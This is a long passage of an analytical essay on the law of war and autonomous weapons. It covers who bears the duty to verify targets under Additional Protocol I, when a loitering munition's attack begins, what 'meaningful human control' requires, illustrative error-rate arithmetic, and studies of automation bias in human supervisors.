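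The Holy See has objected to autonomous weapons for years. Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021) quotes Pope Francis's 2020 warning that they would "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency". In 2024 he told the G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. His successor, Leo XIV, told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported that month. "Oversight" is a looser word than Francis used, because someone who only watches a weapon, with the power to stop it, could be said to exercise it.

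## Why can a legal duty not be handed to software?

Even if a government rejects the moral arguments for keeping people in the decision to kill, the law of war still requires someone to check that a target is military. When a munition finds its own targets, it does the checking, but the duty remains with people because a machine cannot hold a legal duty. This does not by itself mean that a person must do the checking.

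People often confuse the claim that an army may not automate certain tasks in an attack with the claim that people still have a duty to see that a task is done lawfully after they automate it. A taxpayer whose software adds up the figures wrongly has still filed a wrong return, but nobody concludes from this that taxpayers must do their sums by hand. Lawyers on both sides of the debate about autonomous weapons mostly accept that the duty stays with people, but they disagree about which tasks a machine may perform.

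### Whom the rules bind

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and protects civilians chiefly in wars between states. Article 48 places the duty of distinction on "the Parties to the conflict". Most of Article 51 does not specify who must comply. It forbids making civilians "the object of attack" and launching attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. An army therefore cannot excuse such an attack by saying that software chose the target.

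Article 57 is more specific about who holds the duties. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military, and they also bear the other duties of precaution and proportionality. The article then returns to wording that doesn't identify who must act. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

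When states negotiated the Protocol, the Swiss and Austrian delegates thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry these duties. Sari shows that, in practice, states have applied the duties to lower ranks too. The British manual extends them from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as he has some discretion in how to carry out the attack. With a loitering munition, this test covers the commander who picks the area and the hours, and the officer who sets how closely a signal must match. It probably does not cover a company engineer who wrote the matching code years earlier with no particular attack in mind.

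The lawyer William Boothby, whom Sari quotes, concludes from the passive wording of Article 57 that it is "agnostic" about whether a human or something else performs the precautions. This is plausible as far as performance goes, since a Harpy that breaks off its dive when the radar stops emitting has, in the ordinary sense, called off an attack. But performing a task does not make a machine the bearer of the duty, just as a rule that the kitchen shall be kept clean places no duty on the dishwashing machine. Something can also only "become apparent" to someone, and a commander who arranges to receive no information can hardly plead that nothing became apparent. The ICRC wants designers to let users monitor an autonomous weapon and switch it off in time, or else to build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

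The Protocol does not bind every state. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The makers of the Phalanx, the Harpy and the Kargu-2 are therefore all based in countries that are not parties. Those countries must still obey customary law, which binds states without a treaty and, according to Sari, includes the duty to verify targets.

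The United States also puts these duties on people. Its Law of War Manual addresses "Persons who plan, authorize or make other decisions in conducting attacks". The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* welcomes this wording because it specifies who has the obligations. The manual is authoritative guidance for Defense Department personnel, according to the department's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. Since July 2023, that guidance has been to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. The previous version stated that customary law contained no such presumption, according to the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*.

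The US Department of Defense requires the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the department replaced "human operator" with "operator" when it revised its definitions. The directive still defines an operator as a person, so the change does not make room for a non-human operator.

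### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the Protocol puts a different duty on each state party. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Officials may have to do this years before any commander plans an attack, and they must examine the weapon's normal or expected uses rather than one particular strike.

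Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, cites Yoram Dinstein's point that using a weapon indiscriminately in one engagement does not make the weapon itself unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes how some critics of autonomous weapons object to the weapons themselves, arguing that the technology cannot satisfy the duty of distinction however sensibly commanders use it. If they are right about a given weapon, the state should reject it at the review, so the question of who verifies its targets does not arise.

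The ICRC argues that reviewers can assess a weapon only if they can understand, predict and explain how it behaves, and that a state must review a weapon again when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. If a weapon went on learning in the field, the state's forces would no longer be using the version it had approved. A commander could not fix this problem by being careful, because the review she relied on would apply to an earlier version.

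### Why the duty does not move

Only someone who can understand a rule, follow it, and answer for breaking it can hold a legal duty. A loitering munition can do none of these things. If an engineer's mistake in the signal library causes the munition to destroy a civilian weather radar, it has still worked as built, because it contains no rule about civilian objects. Only people could have had a duty to prevent the strike.

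More capable software weakens part of this argument. Current language models can state Article 57 and apply it to a hypothetical strike, often well, so it is no longer obvious that software cannot grasp or follow a rule. But this ability does not make software answerable for a breach. An army can delete or retrain a model that has caused an unlawful attack, much as it would scrap or repair any faulty equipment. The model has no money to compensate the victims, and nobody knows whether deletion would punish it.

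Another argument is that using a tool to perform a duty does not transfer the duty to the tool. A commander might check a target through binoculars, through a drone's camera, or with software that labels what the camera sees, and the duty to check is hers in each case. She also keeps that duty if she sends a scout to look at a building, though the scout takes on duties of his own. Software has no duties, so if hers lapsed when she relied on software, nobody would hold that duty, and armies could shed their obligations by buying equipment.

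The ICRC also concludes that human commanders and combatants must fulfil the legal duties that govern attacks. It reasons that states and armed groups are "abstract entities" that can apply the law only through the decisions and actions of human beings. UN drafts likewise say that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines.

Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that autonomous weapons may one day do the analysis as well as people or better. He also quotes Masahiro Kurosaki's view that the human-centred approach is merely a product of the law's history. Kurosaki is right that states could write different rules. But Jensen's argument is about who may perform the analysis. One can accept it and still hold that an officer who relied on a bad analysis broke the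 law.

Some lawyers make the opposite mistake of inferring that a task cannot be delegated to a machine because the duty cannot. Sadjad Soltanzadeh, for example, regards respect for legal norms as an obligation that logically nobody can delegate to a machine. That may well be true, but it does not rule out having a machine carry out the steps by which a person respects those norms.

Damian Copeland argues more specifically that because some rules use words that seem to presuppose a human mind, such as "recognise" and "doubt", a state could insist that people perform or directly control the functions those rules govern. Article 50, for instance, says that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Sari replies that software gives effect to this rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level.

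His reply is only partly convincing, because a confidence score measures how well an object fits the software's existing categories. A classifier can give a vehicle a very high score as an army lorry while having no category for the refugees riding in the back. A soldier who saw them would hesitate, but the score might stay high. Still, this objection applies to a particular kind of software, and better software might overcome it.

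### Companies, electronic persons and moral machines

Companies seem to be a counterexample, because a company has no mind but can own property, owe duties, pay damages and, in many countries, stand trial. States are also legal persons, and they hold most of the duties in the law of war. So a duty-holder evidently does not need a mind of its own.

Companies and states have people who can read a rule for them, decide to comply, and change course when a court finds against them. Software has no such people unless the law appoints someone, and then that person is the one who complies. A company's liability also does not release the people who act for it. A director who commits fraud can go to prison even if the company pays a fine. The Nuremberg tribunal took a similar view of states in 1946, holding that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities".

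In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. The proposal concerned civil liability, not war, and it met strong opposition from specialists in robotics and law. By 2020 the Parliament itself had stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

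Legislators could still create such a status, much as they created companies. An electronic person could hold an insurance policy and pay victims from it, which might compensate them faster than a lawsuit against a ministry. But it might also shield whoever set it up from liability. Shareholders of a limited company normally lose only what they have invested, and a manufacturer would have reason to want the same protection from claims about its weapons. Making a machine liable would release people from responsibility only if the law said so, but some of those who would benefit might well lobby for such a law.

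If software became a moral agent, able to understand why it should spare civilians and deserving blame if it did not, the argument that it cannot hold a duty would fail. Its commander would be in roughly the same position as she is with a soldier, who is also a moral agent and whose legal duties do not cancel hers. She might reasonably rely on a machine with a good record, as she relies on an experienced pilot, and might deserve less blame if it did something nobody could have foreseen. But she would still have to plan the attack with care.

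Under Article 51 of the Protocol, an attacker must still take precautions when the enemy unlawfully hides behind civilians. It would be odd if wrongful harm caused by the attacker's own machine released the attacker from that duty.

### What counts as one attack

If people keep the duties, they still need to know when to perform them. They might have to assess each target, each attack, or only the decision to deploy the weapon. Which of these is required depends heavily on what counts as an "attack". Article 49 defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which does not settle when an attack begins or ends.

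Suppose a crew launches a munition at six in the morning to attack any hostile air-defence radar in a valley. It can search for two and a half hours, the endurance that Sari's sources give for the Harpy. (Jensen cites up to nine hours for a later model, the Harpy NG.) At seven, displaced families camp beside one of the radars. At ten past eight, the munition detects that radar and dives at it.

On a narrow reading, the attack begins when the munition commits to that radar. Diego Mauri, for example, holds that a weapon system attacks when it releases force against a selected target. If a person must assess every attack at that moment, someone has to look at the radar at ten past eight, and the weapon can no longer work autonomously. Jonathan Kwik observes that the narrowest reading of "attack" essentially rules out autonomous systems.

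On a broad reading, everything from the launch to the last strike is one attack. A single assessment at six o'clock might then cover the strike at ten past eight, and perhaps five others if the crew had launched six munitions. This would be convenient for the crew, but it is a worry for the families because a commander could define the attack so broadly that her assessment barely addressed any particular strike. The Protocol sets some limits on this, such as Article 51's ban on bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one.

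The ICRC takes a position between these two. It counts each selection and engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, but holds that this attack begins when someone activates the weapon. It compares this with the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment the mines are laid. The crew must therefore assess at six o'clock every strike the munition could make in the valley before its time runs out, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes such as the arrival of civilians. They can do this only if they restrict the targets, the area and the time, which is why the ICRC wants a treaty to impose such limits.

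Because the attack starts early, the duty to cancel or suspend it also applies throughout the search. If the crew learn about the camp at half past seven, they must do everything feasible to call the munition off. They cannot simply say that it has no radio link. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed, so the rules may require the crew to use a weapon they can recall.

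Assessing proportionality is harder still, because many states compare civilian harm with the advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this when the strikes are part of the same operation. For example, if six munitions are clearing the way for a raid on the enemy's air-defence system, the crew may judge the value of destroying each radar in light of the whole operation. But the operation must have defined limits, and unrelated strikes by the same weapon need separate assessments.

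### Can anyone verify a target nobody has found?

Sari thinks the ICRC has chosen the wrong moment. He divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law permits attacking such a target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the other steps. He calls the last step individuation. In a conventional NATO operation, it is the crew's final check before firing.

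He mainly argues that this duty concerns a specific person or object. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have read the law the same way. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful. Danish and Norwegian manuals also state that putting something on an approved target list does not complete the duty, and that forces must keep checking until the attack.

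At six o'clock the crew in the example have chosen a category of target but have no particular radar to check. The munition selects one later, when it finds a match and dives. Sari argues that the crew therefore cannot have finished verifying the target when they launched.

Weapons that recognise targets from camera images leave more of the targeting to the machine. Sari imagines a munition modelled on the SPICE-250 and programmed to look for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. It has to classify each vehicle by learned visual features, rank the candidates, and track the one it selects until impact. If it also adjusts those features as it learns, it is hard to tell whether the munition is applying the crew's legal decision or making a new one.

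Proportionality causes the same difficulty. Nobody can weigh the danger to the families in the camp before knowing that the munition will dive on the radar beside them. Sari sees three ways of dealing with this:

- The munition can send its data to a person who makes the assessment, which takes time and a working link.
- It can make the assessment itself, which Sari considers beyond current systems.
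- Programmers can make it break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which asks less of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful. Avoiding all damage to civilian property would be harder than avoiding civilians.

Sari then argues that if a machine may never make a legal assessment, and nobody can complete the assessment before the machine has found a target, no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept this conclusion because they think the law requires a discretion that machines cannot exercise. The ICRC does not, since it would allow some autonomous weapons under strict limits. Sari concludes that the ICRC should give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments.

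The ICRC has a better reply than Sari allows. If the crew have established that every source of radar signals in the valley is a hostile air-defence radar, and that nothing else will arrive before the munition's time runs out, they have verified whichever one it hits, without needing to know which. But this works only in a closed and well-observed area. Where new objects can enter, the crew are predicting what kind of object the munition will find, which is weaker than checking the object itself.

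The ICRC's demand is also stricter than the treaty in one respect, because it requires users to "ensure" that every possible strike will comply with the law. The states that drafted Article 57 considered a duty to "ensure" that targets were military, but rejected it as unrealistic and required attackers to do everything feasible instead. The ICRC softens its demand by referring to reasonably foreseeable changes, so the practical difference may be small, but its wording makes existing law sound more demanding than it is.

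Under Sari's approach, the duty to do everything feasible requires a person's involvement if that person can feasibly check the radar with more confidence than the munition can, other things being equal. He would let a machine carry out all four parts of verification only if it is good enough and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians. This seems the better reading of Article 57, although it gives commanders a tempting argument for leaving people out, since they can nearly always say that waiting for a person would mean losing the target.

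Somebody also has to turn the required certainty into a software setting, and national manuals disagree about how much certainty to require. Norway's manual requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, while those of France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari rejects any fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would gain and how much harm a mistake would do. A munition with one setting for its whole flight cannot adjust as these change. The officer should therefore choose a setting for the place within the munition's reach where a mistake would do the most harm, such as a village at the end of the valley, rather than for the empty hillside where the flight begins.

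The ICRC's approach requires a human assessment at launch that covers every possible strike, and the crew must then be ready to call the munition off. Sari's requires verification of each target, though not always by a person. Under both, the crew and their commanders still owe the duty at ten past eight, just as they did at six. But Article 57 requires them only to do what is feasible. If they checked the library, watched the valley as well as they could and had no better weapon available, they have met their duty to verify the target even if the munition hits a civilian radar.

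## What must people know and be able to do to be in control?

A crew that has checked its munition's signal library, watched the target area and kept a radio link has some control over what the munition hits. It would have much less if it launched the same munition over a town it had never observed, even though a person activates the weapon in both cases. Enough control is usually called "meaningful human control", which means that people understand and direct a weapon's use of force well enough to answer for it. Writers on the subject largely agree that this requires knowledge of the weapon and the place, time to judge and some power to intervene. They disagree about how much of each is enough and whether more of one can make up for less of another.

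### Where the standard came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But his ministry's 2011 doctrine said that once an unmanned aircraft could search for a type of target and report what it found, letting it fire without human approval would be "only a small technical step". The ministry considered this legal as long as the system properly assessed the rules on attack, though it expected that to be hard.

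In *Killer Robots* (2013), the campaign group Article 36 urged the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" matters because someone always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so requiring only "human control" would exclude almost nothing. The group wanted the people planning an attack to have information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target. It also wanted a person to start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible to be accountable for the outcome.

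Read strictly, this would exclude every weapon that finds its own targets, since nobody learns about the specific object before the weapon strikes it. Three years later the group proposed a less strict requirement, that users know what types of object the weapon will treat as targets, including types they do not intend to hit (Article 36, 2016). It also wanted the technology to behave predictably, seldom fail, fail safely when it does, and be simple enough for its users to understand. People must make their judgement close enough to the attack that their information is still accurate, and a weapon that runs for a long time may need a way to stop it.

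Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons already in use. They found that operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure their actions are lawful. Designers also test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators. CNAS (2015), the American think tank that published the study, specified testing in a realistic operating environment. The list does not include a separate power to intervene, which makes sense for a list based on existing weapons, because an artillery shell cannot be called back once fired. In Just Security, Horowitz and Scharre objected to any definition that rules out weapons used without controversy for decades, because it would miss what is new about autonomy.

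People also used the phrase without saying what they wanted humans to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, listed the weapon system, its critical functions and the individual attack as possibilities. The choice matters because a crew that can switch off its munition at any moment controls the weapon, but has little control over the attack if it does not know who is in the valley.

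### Tracking and tracing

These lists do not explain why their conditions, and not others, make control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to derive the conditions from a theory of moral responsibility.

The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so the process does not respond to a reason the person accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's reasons.

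Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as part of the process. When a commander attacks with a munition, her decision, the crew's procedures and the munition's software together produce the strike. The whole arrangement has to meet the two requirements, which they call tracking and tracing, so nobody necessarily has to make a decision at the moment of the attack.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. This depends on what would have happened as well as on what did happen. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a system reports that there are no children at a target. Tracking requires that the system would have reported children if they had been there, and that the attack would then have changed in the way the commander's reasons required.

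Their example of a tracking failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no mistakes, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing means that the system's conduct leads back to at least one person who designed or used it. This person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Tracing is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car properly when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand.

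### Two strikes

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition against air-defence radars in a valley that her scouts have watched for two days. If a family had camped beside one of the radars, the scouts would have seen them and the crew would have called the munition off. If one of the radars had been a civilian weather radar, its signal would not have matched the munition's library of target signals. The strike therefore meets the tracking condition. The strike also meets the tracing condition, because the commander has used the munition in exercises, knows how it tends to go wrong and expects to answer for what it hits.

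Another commander sends a camera-guided munition against army lorries near a market town, and it destroys one. Most of the army lorries in the software's training pictures had canvas covers, and the software has learned to detect the canvas. Its engineers know this, but they assume commanders will keep the munition away from civilian traffic. The commander accepts that she will be accountable for the strike, but she believes the software recognises army lorries.

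This strike hit a lawful target but met neither condition. If a market trader's covered lorry had come along first, the munition would have hit that instead, so it was not responding to the commander's reason for attacking. The commander felt responsible for the strike but did not understand the weapon, and the engineers who did understand it felt no responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this division of knowledge and conclude that such a weapon is outside meaningful human control. An advantage of their theory is that we can use it to fault a strike that hit a lawful target only by luck, which we could not do by counting dead civilians.

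The theory is less helpful about how much control is enough. It requires the system to respond to the "relevant" reasons of the "relevant" people, but leaves others to decide how reliable that response must be. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon because she does not care about civilians could satisfy both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable conduct. Miller (2025) finds the same ambiguity in the word "meaningful", which can mean either that control is effective or that a responsible person uses it well.

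The theory also bears on whether somebody must approve each attack shortly before it happens, as Asaro thinks. Roorda argues that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures and only use autonomous weapons where the weapons will behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that the procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. These considerations include its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could shut it down immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over. A procedure that requires a general to consider all this can't ensure that she understands it.

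### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, gives the most detailed practical account. It drew on a workshop where experts worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air. By its test, users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise judgement over the force it applies. The experts disagreed about whether better technology could one day remove the need for human judgement, but both sides accepted that users should limit what the weapon can do, control its surroundings and supervise it.

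The type of target is probably the most important limit on the weapon. A warship remains a military object throughout the search, but a bridge may stop being a lawful target when the army no longer uses it, and a soldier can surrender in a second. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that a person will probably have to control or supervise weapons that target people in real time in all circumstances. The target profile also has to be narrow, because a profile like "vehicle with a hot engine" fits a bus as well as a tank.

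Area and duration matter because people and objects move. In places of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer search always means less control, as Article 36 argued. But a commander may know more about a large stretch of open sea than about a few streets. Users also need to know how many munitions the weapon can release and how large their explosions are, because these limit the damage from a mistake. The weapon should stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its area, runs out of time or malfunctions.

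Controlling the surroundings mostly means keeping civilians out. Navies and air-defence units warn ships and aircraft away from an exclusion zone, and armies put fences and signs around minefields. Fences and signs did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, which a treaty banned in 1997. An exclusion zone works better when the force that declares it can also see who has entered and switch the weapon off when someone does.

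A person supervising an autonomous weapon has to perceive the target and what is near it, which is easier with live video than with a symbol on a radar display. A command to stop also has to reach the weapon in time, and the delay can range from milliseconds to minutes. Boulanin and colleagues advise against relying on supervision alone, partly because people are bad at watching machines that usually work.

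They also cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people by this formula, and ten such drones need 21. Much of the military appeal of a swarm is that a few people can run many drones, so armed forces are unlikely to adopt this ratio for swarms.

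No fixed combination of these measures suits every mission. A munition on its way to the search area needs less supervision than one that is armed and searching. If the user cannot observe the area well, the target profile should be narrower and the search shorter. This flexibility is sensible, but it lets a commander skip an inconvenient measure by claiming that another compensates for it. She should have to show that it does, and for some measures she can do so with arithmetic.

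### How many wrong attacks to expect

Some artillery shells already release munitions that search a small area for the heat of a vehicle's engine. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) notes that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match the same profile. It asks whether a commander may use a weapon knowing that it will misidentify a certain percentage of objects as targets. The answer depends partly on how many objects that percentage would represent in a particular place.

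Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of munition detects 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. An army releases enough of these munitions to attack every vehicle they classify as military in an area with 5 military and 295 civilian vehicles. On average, they will attack 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 military vehicles and 295 × 0.01 = 2.95 civilian ones. About two in five attacks are therefore wrong, even though the software classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly. This happens because the area has far more civilian vehicles than military ones.

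Now suppose the commander restricts the search to a smaller area, which still contains all 5 military vehicles but only 25 civilian ones.

| | Large area | Small area |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 5 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles | 295 | 25 |
| Expected correct attacks | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected wrong attacks | 2.95 | 0.25 |
| Wrong attacks as a share of all attacks | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack | 95% | 22% |

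The software is the same in both columns. To get 0.25 wrong attacks in the large area, engineers would have to reduce its error rate on civilian vehicles from 1% to about 0.085%. The commander can get the same result by choosing the smaller area, provided she knows where the military vehicles are.

Limiting the number of engagements reduces the number of civilian vehicles hit, but not the proportion of munitions that hit them. If the army sends only five munitions to the large area and each attacks the first match it finds, about two will hit civilian vehicles, down from roughly three.

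These figures assume that the munitions examine every vehicle exactly once and attack everything they identify as military. They also assume that every military vehicle is a lawful target, though military ambulances are not. The last row of the table also assumes that errors are independent of one another.

Duration changes the result because a munition that circles for an hour may scan the same car many times. If it scans a civilian car ten times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, the probability that it mistakes the car for a target at least once is nearly 10%. With enough munitions, the expected number of wrong attacks in the large area would then be about 28. But a munition that classified a car correctly the first time will probably do so again, so the true figure would be between 3 and 28.

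The error rate can also change with conditions. If dust or a new kind of camouflage raises it from 1% to 5%, the expected number of wrong attacks rises to nearly 15 in the large area and 1.25 in the small one. People on the ground may not notice the change until the munitions have struck.

Errors can also be correlated, which an average does not show. Suppose the 25 civilian vehicles in the small area are identical aid lorries, and there is a 1% chance that the software mistakes this model for an army lorry. The expected number of wrong attacks is still 0.25, but there is a 99% chance that the munitions hit no aid lorry and a 1% chance that they treat all 25 as targets. The program that recognised wolves by the snow would make correlated errors, because it would mistake every husky in the snow for a wolf.

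The calculation leaves out people. A civilian vehicle may contain one driver or forty children, and an attack that correctly targets an army lorry can still kill someone walking past it. The commander still has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

### Testing and predictability

The 1% in the example has to come from tests, and it applies only to conditions like those tested. Engineers can't foresee how a weapon will behave in every situation, even when its software is simple and follows fixed rules, because the result of applying a rule depends on what the weapon encounters. Boulanin and colleagues say users must know enough to predict what the weapon will do where they intend to use it, but need not know its inner workings. They also recommend trials with the people who will operate the weapon, which can show whether the form of control its designers intended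 works in practice.

Learning during a mission would make both test results and legal reviews out of date. Miller thinks that a weapon that can learn may still be acceptable under restrictions, and that its unpredictability might be low if its software cannot update itself during a mission. Preventing such updates seems a minor drawback for most missions, but it means that if the enemy introduces a new decoy, the munitions will keep attacking it until engineers have changed and retested the software.

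Miller treats control as a matter of degree and lists other factors that affect how much unpredictability is acceptable, such as the size of the warhead, the weapon's range, the quality of its sensor data and how close civilians are. He also includes the stakes, such as whether a country is fighting for its survival, as Ukraine arguably is. High stakes might justify accepting less control, but they do not give the commander more of it, so it would be misleading to call control meaningful because the war is desperate.

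Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, advise against assessing "autonomous weapons" as a class, because designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. They recommend that developers instead keep a record of each autonomous capability, such as navigation or target recognition. The record would cover the capability's intended uses, how engineers programmed it, its known risks, and the components and outside networks it depends on. It would also list what could go wrong at each stage from design to deployment, and developers would update it if the intended use changed.

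Testing each capability separately is not enough, because an error in one can cause errors in others. A munition might recognise vehicles perfectly but, after a navigation error, search a village that the commander had excluded. Conn and colleagues want testers to check whether software that recognises people can detect that someone is wounded or surrendering, whether it can assess the person's surroundings, and whether disguises and decoys defeat it. Operators need training in the software's limitations and in how they might misuse it.

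These are the right questions, and the engineers in the lorry example would have had to write down what they knew about the canvas covers. But the criteria set no minimum standard. A state can use them to help find out that its munition mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones, but it must still decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

### Is the standard too vague?

Many critics think that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be a legal standard. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls it "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement", although he supports the standard and proposes a three-factor test to refine it. The group Article 36 replies that it always intended the phrase to structure a debate, not to settle it, and that alternatives such as "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on what they require.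 The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and UN drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) see an advantage in the "constructive ambiguity" of "meaningful human control", which helps states with different views talk to each other, but they too think it still has to be defined.

The reply was convincing in 2013, when the aim was to start a discussion. It is less convincing after more than ten years of talks, because a commander cannot tell from the phrase "meaningful human control" whether she may let a munition search for two hours or for six. Vague terms can be workable in the law of war. Officers learn to apply "feasible" and "excessive" from manuals, training and court judgments, but they have far less guidance of this kind for meaningful human control. The practical measures could supply some of it. For example,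 an army could require the commander to record, before launch, the area, the maximum search time, the number of munitions and the number of wrong attacks she expects.

A more precise standard again raises Horowitz and Scharre's worry about banning accepted weapons. If control required a person to approve each target, a ship's Phalanx gun would fail in its automatic mode, though few people object to it. The gun does well on the practical measures because it fires at incoming missiles and aircraft, at short range, with a crew that can stop it. An anti-personnel mine does badly on nearly all of them. A standard based on these measures would therefore distinguish the two weapons better than a rule requiring approval of each target, which both would fail.

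### What if the link fails?

Another objection is that supervision is impossible in the situations where armed forces most want autonomy. An enemy can jam the radio link, a submarine can lose contact, and a missile may arrive before anyone can react. If control requires the power to intervene, weapons used in these situations are not under control. If it does not, armed forces seem free to drop supervision whenever it is inconvenient.

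Boulanin and colleagues reply that supervision is only one kind of control. An army that expects jamming has to choose a narrower target profile, a smaller area or a shorter search, and build in a mechanism that ends the mission. They add that some human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable surroundings. Their position could allow a weapon without a communications link that hunts warships for an hour in a closed patch of sea, but not one that hunts lorries around a town for an afternoon, because no setting chosen at launch can account for a school bus that arrives later.

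Losing the link matters more the longer a weapon runs. The artillery munition that searches for engine heat works independently only from its launch until it explodes or self-destructs, so little can change. A munition that can circle for hours needs either a link or a place where nothing unexpected will turn up. States could require such munitions to destroy themselves whenever they lose contact. That would preserve the power to intervene, but it would let the enemy defeat them with a jammer, so armed forces that expect heavy jamming would probably resist the rule.

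## Does a person who approves or supervises a strike really decide?

A person who approves or supervises a strike really decides only if they are fairly likely to notice when the system proposes a school bus instead of an army lorry, and to refuse. A radio link and the authority to refuse achieve little if the person never refuses.

The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by missing something because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

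### Experiments with civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones. After five practice rounds, participants had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

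People with a moderate background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on the AI most. The researchers estimate that this group changed their answer after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for people with the most. They think people with a little background know enough to trust an algorithm but not enough to see where it fails.

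If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make them rely on it too much. But the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned about AI. It also counted every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one, so the most experienced group did not necessarily judge better. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the sample included few experts.

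*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance. Participants saw eight images in succession for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

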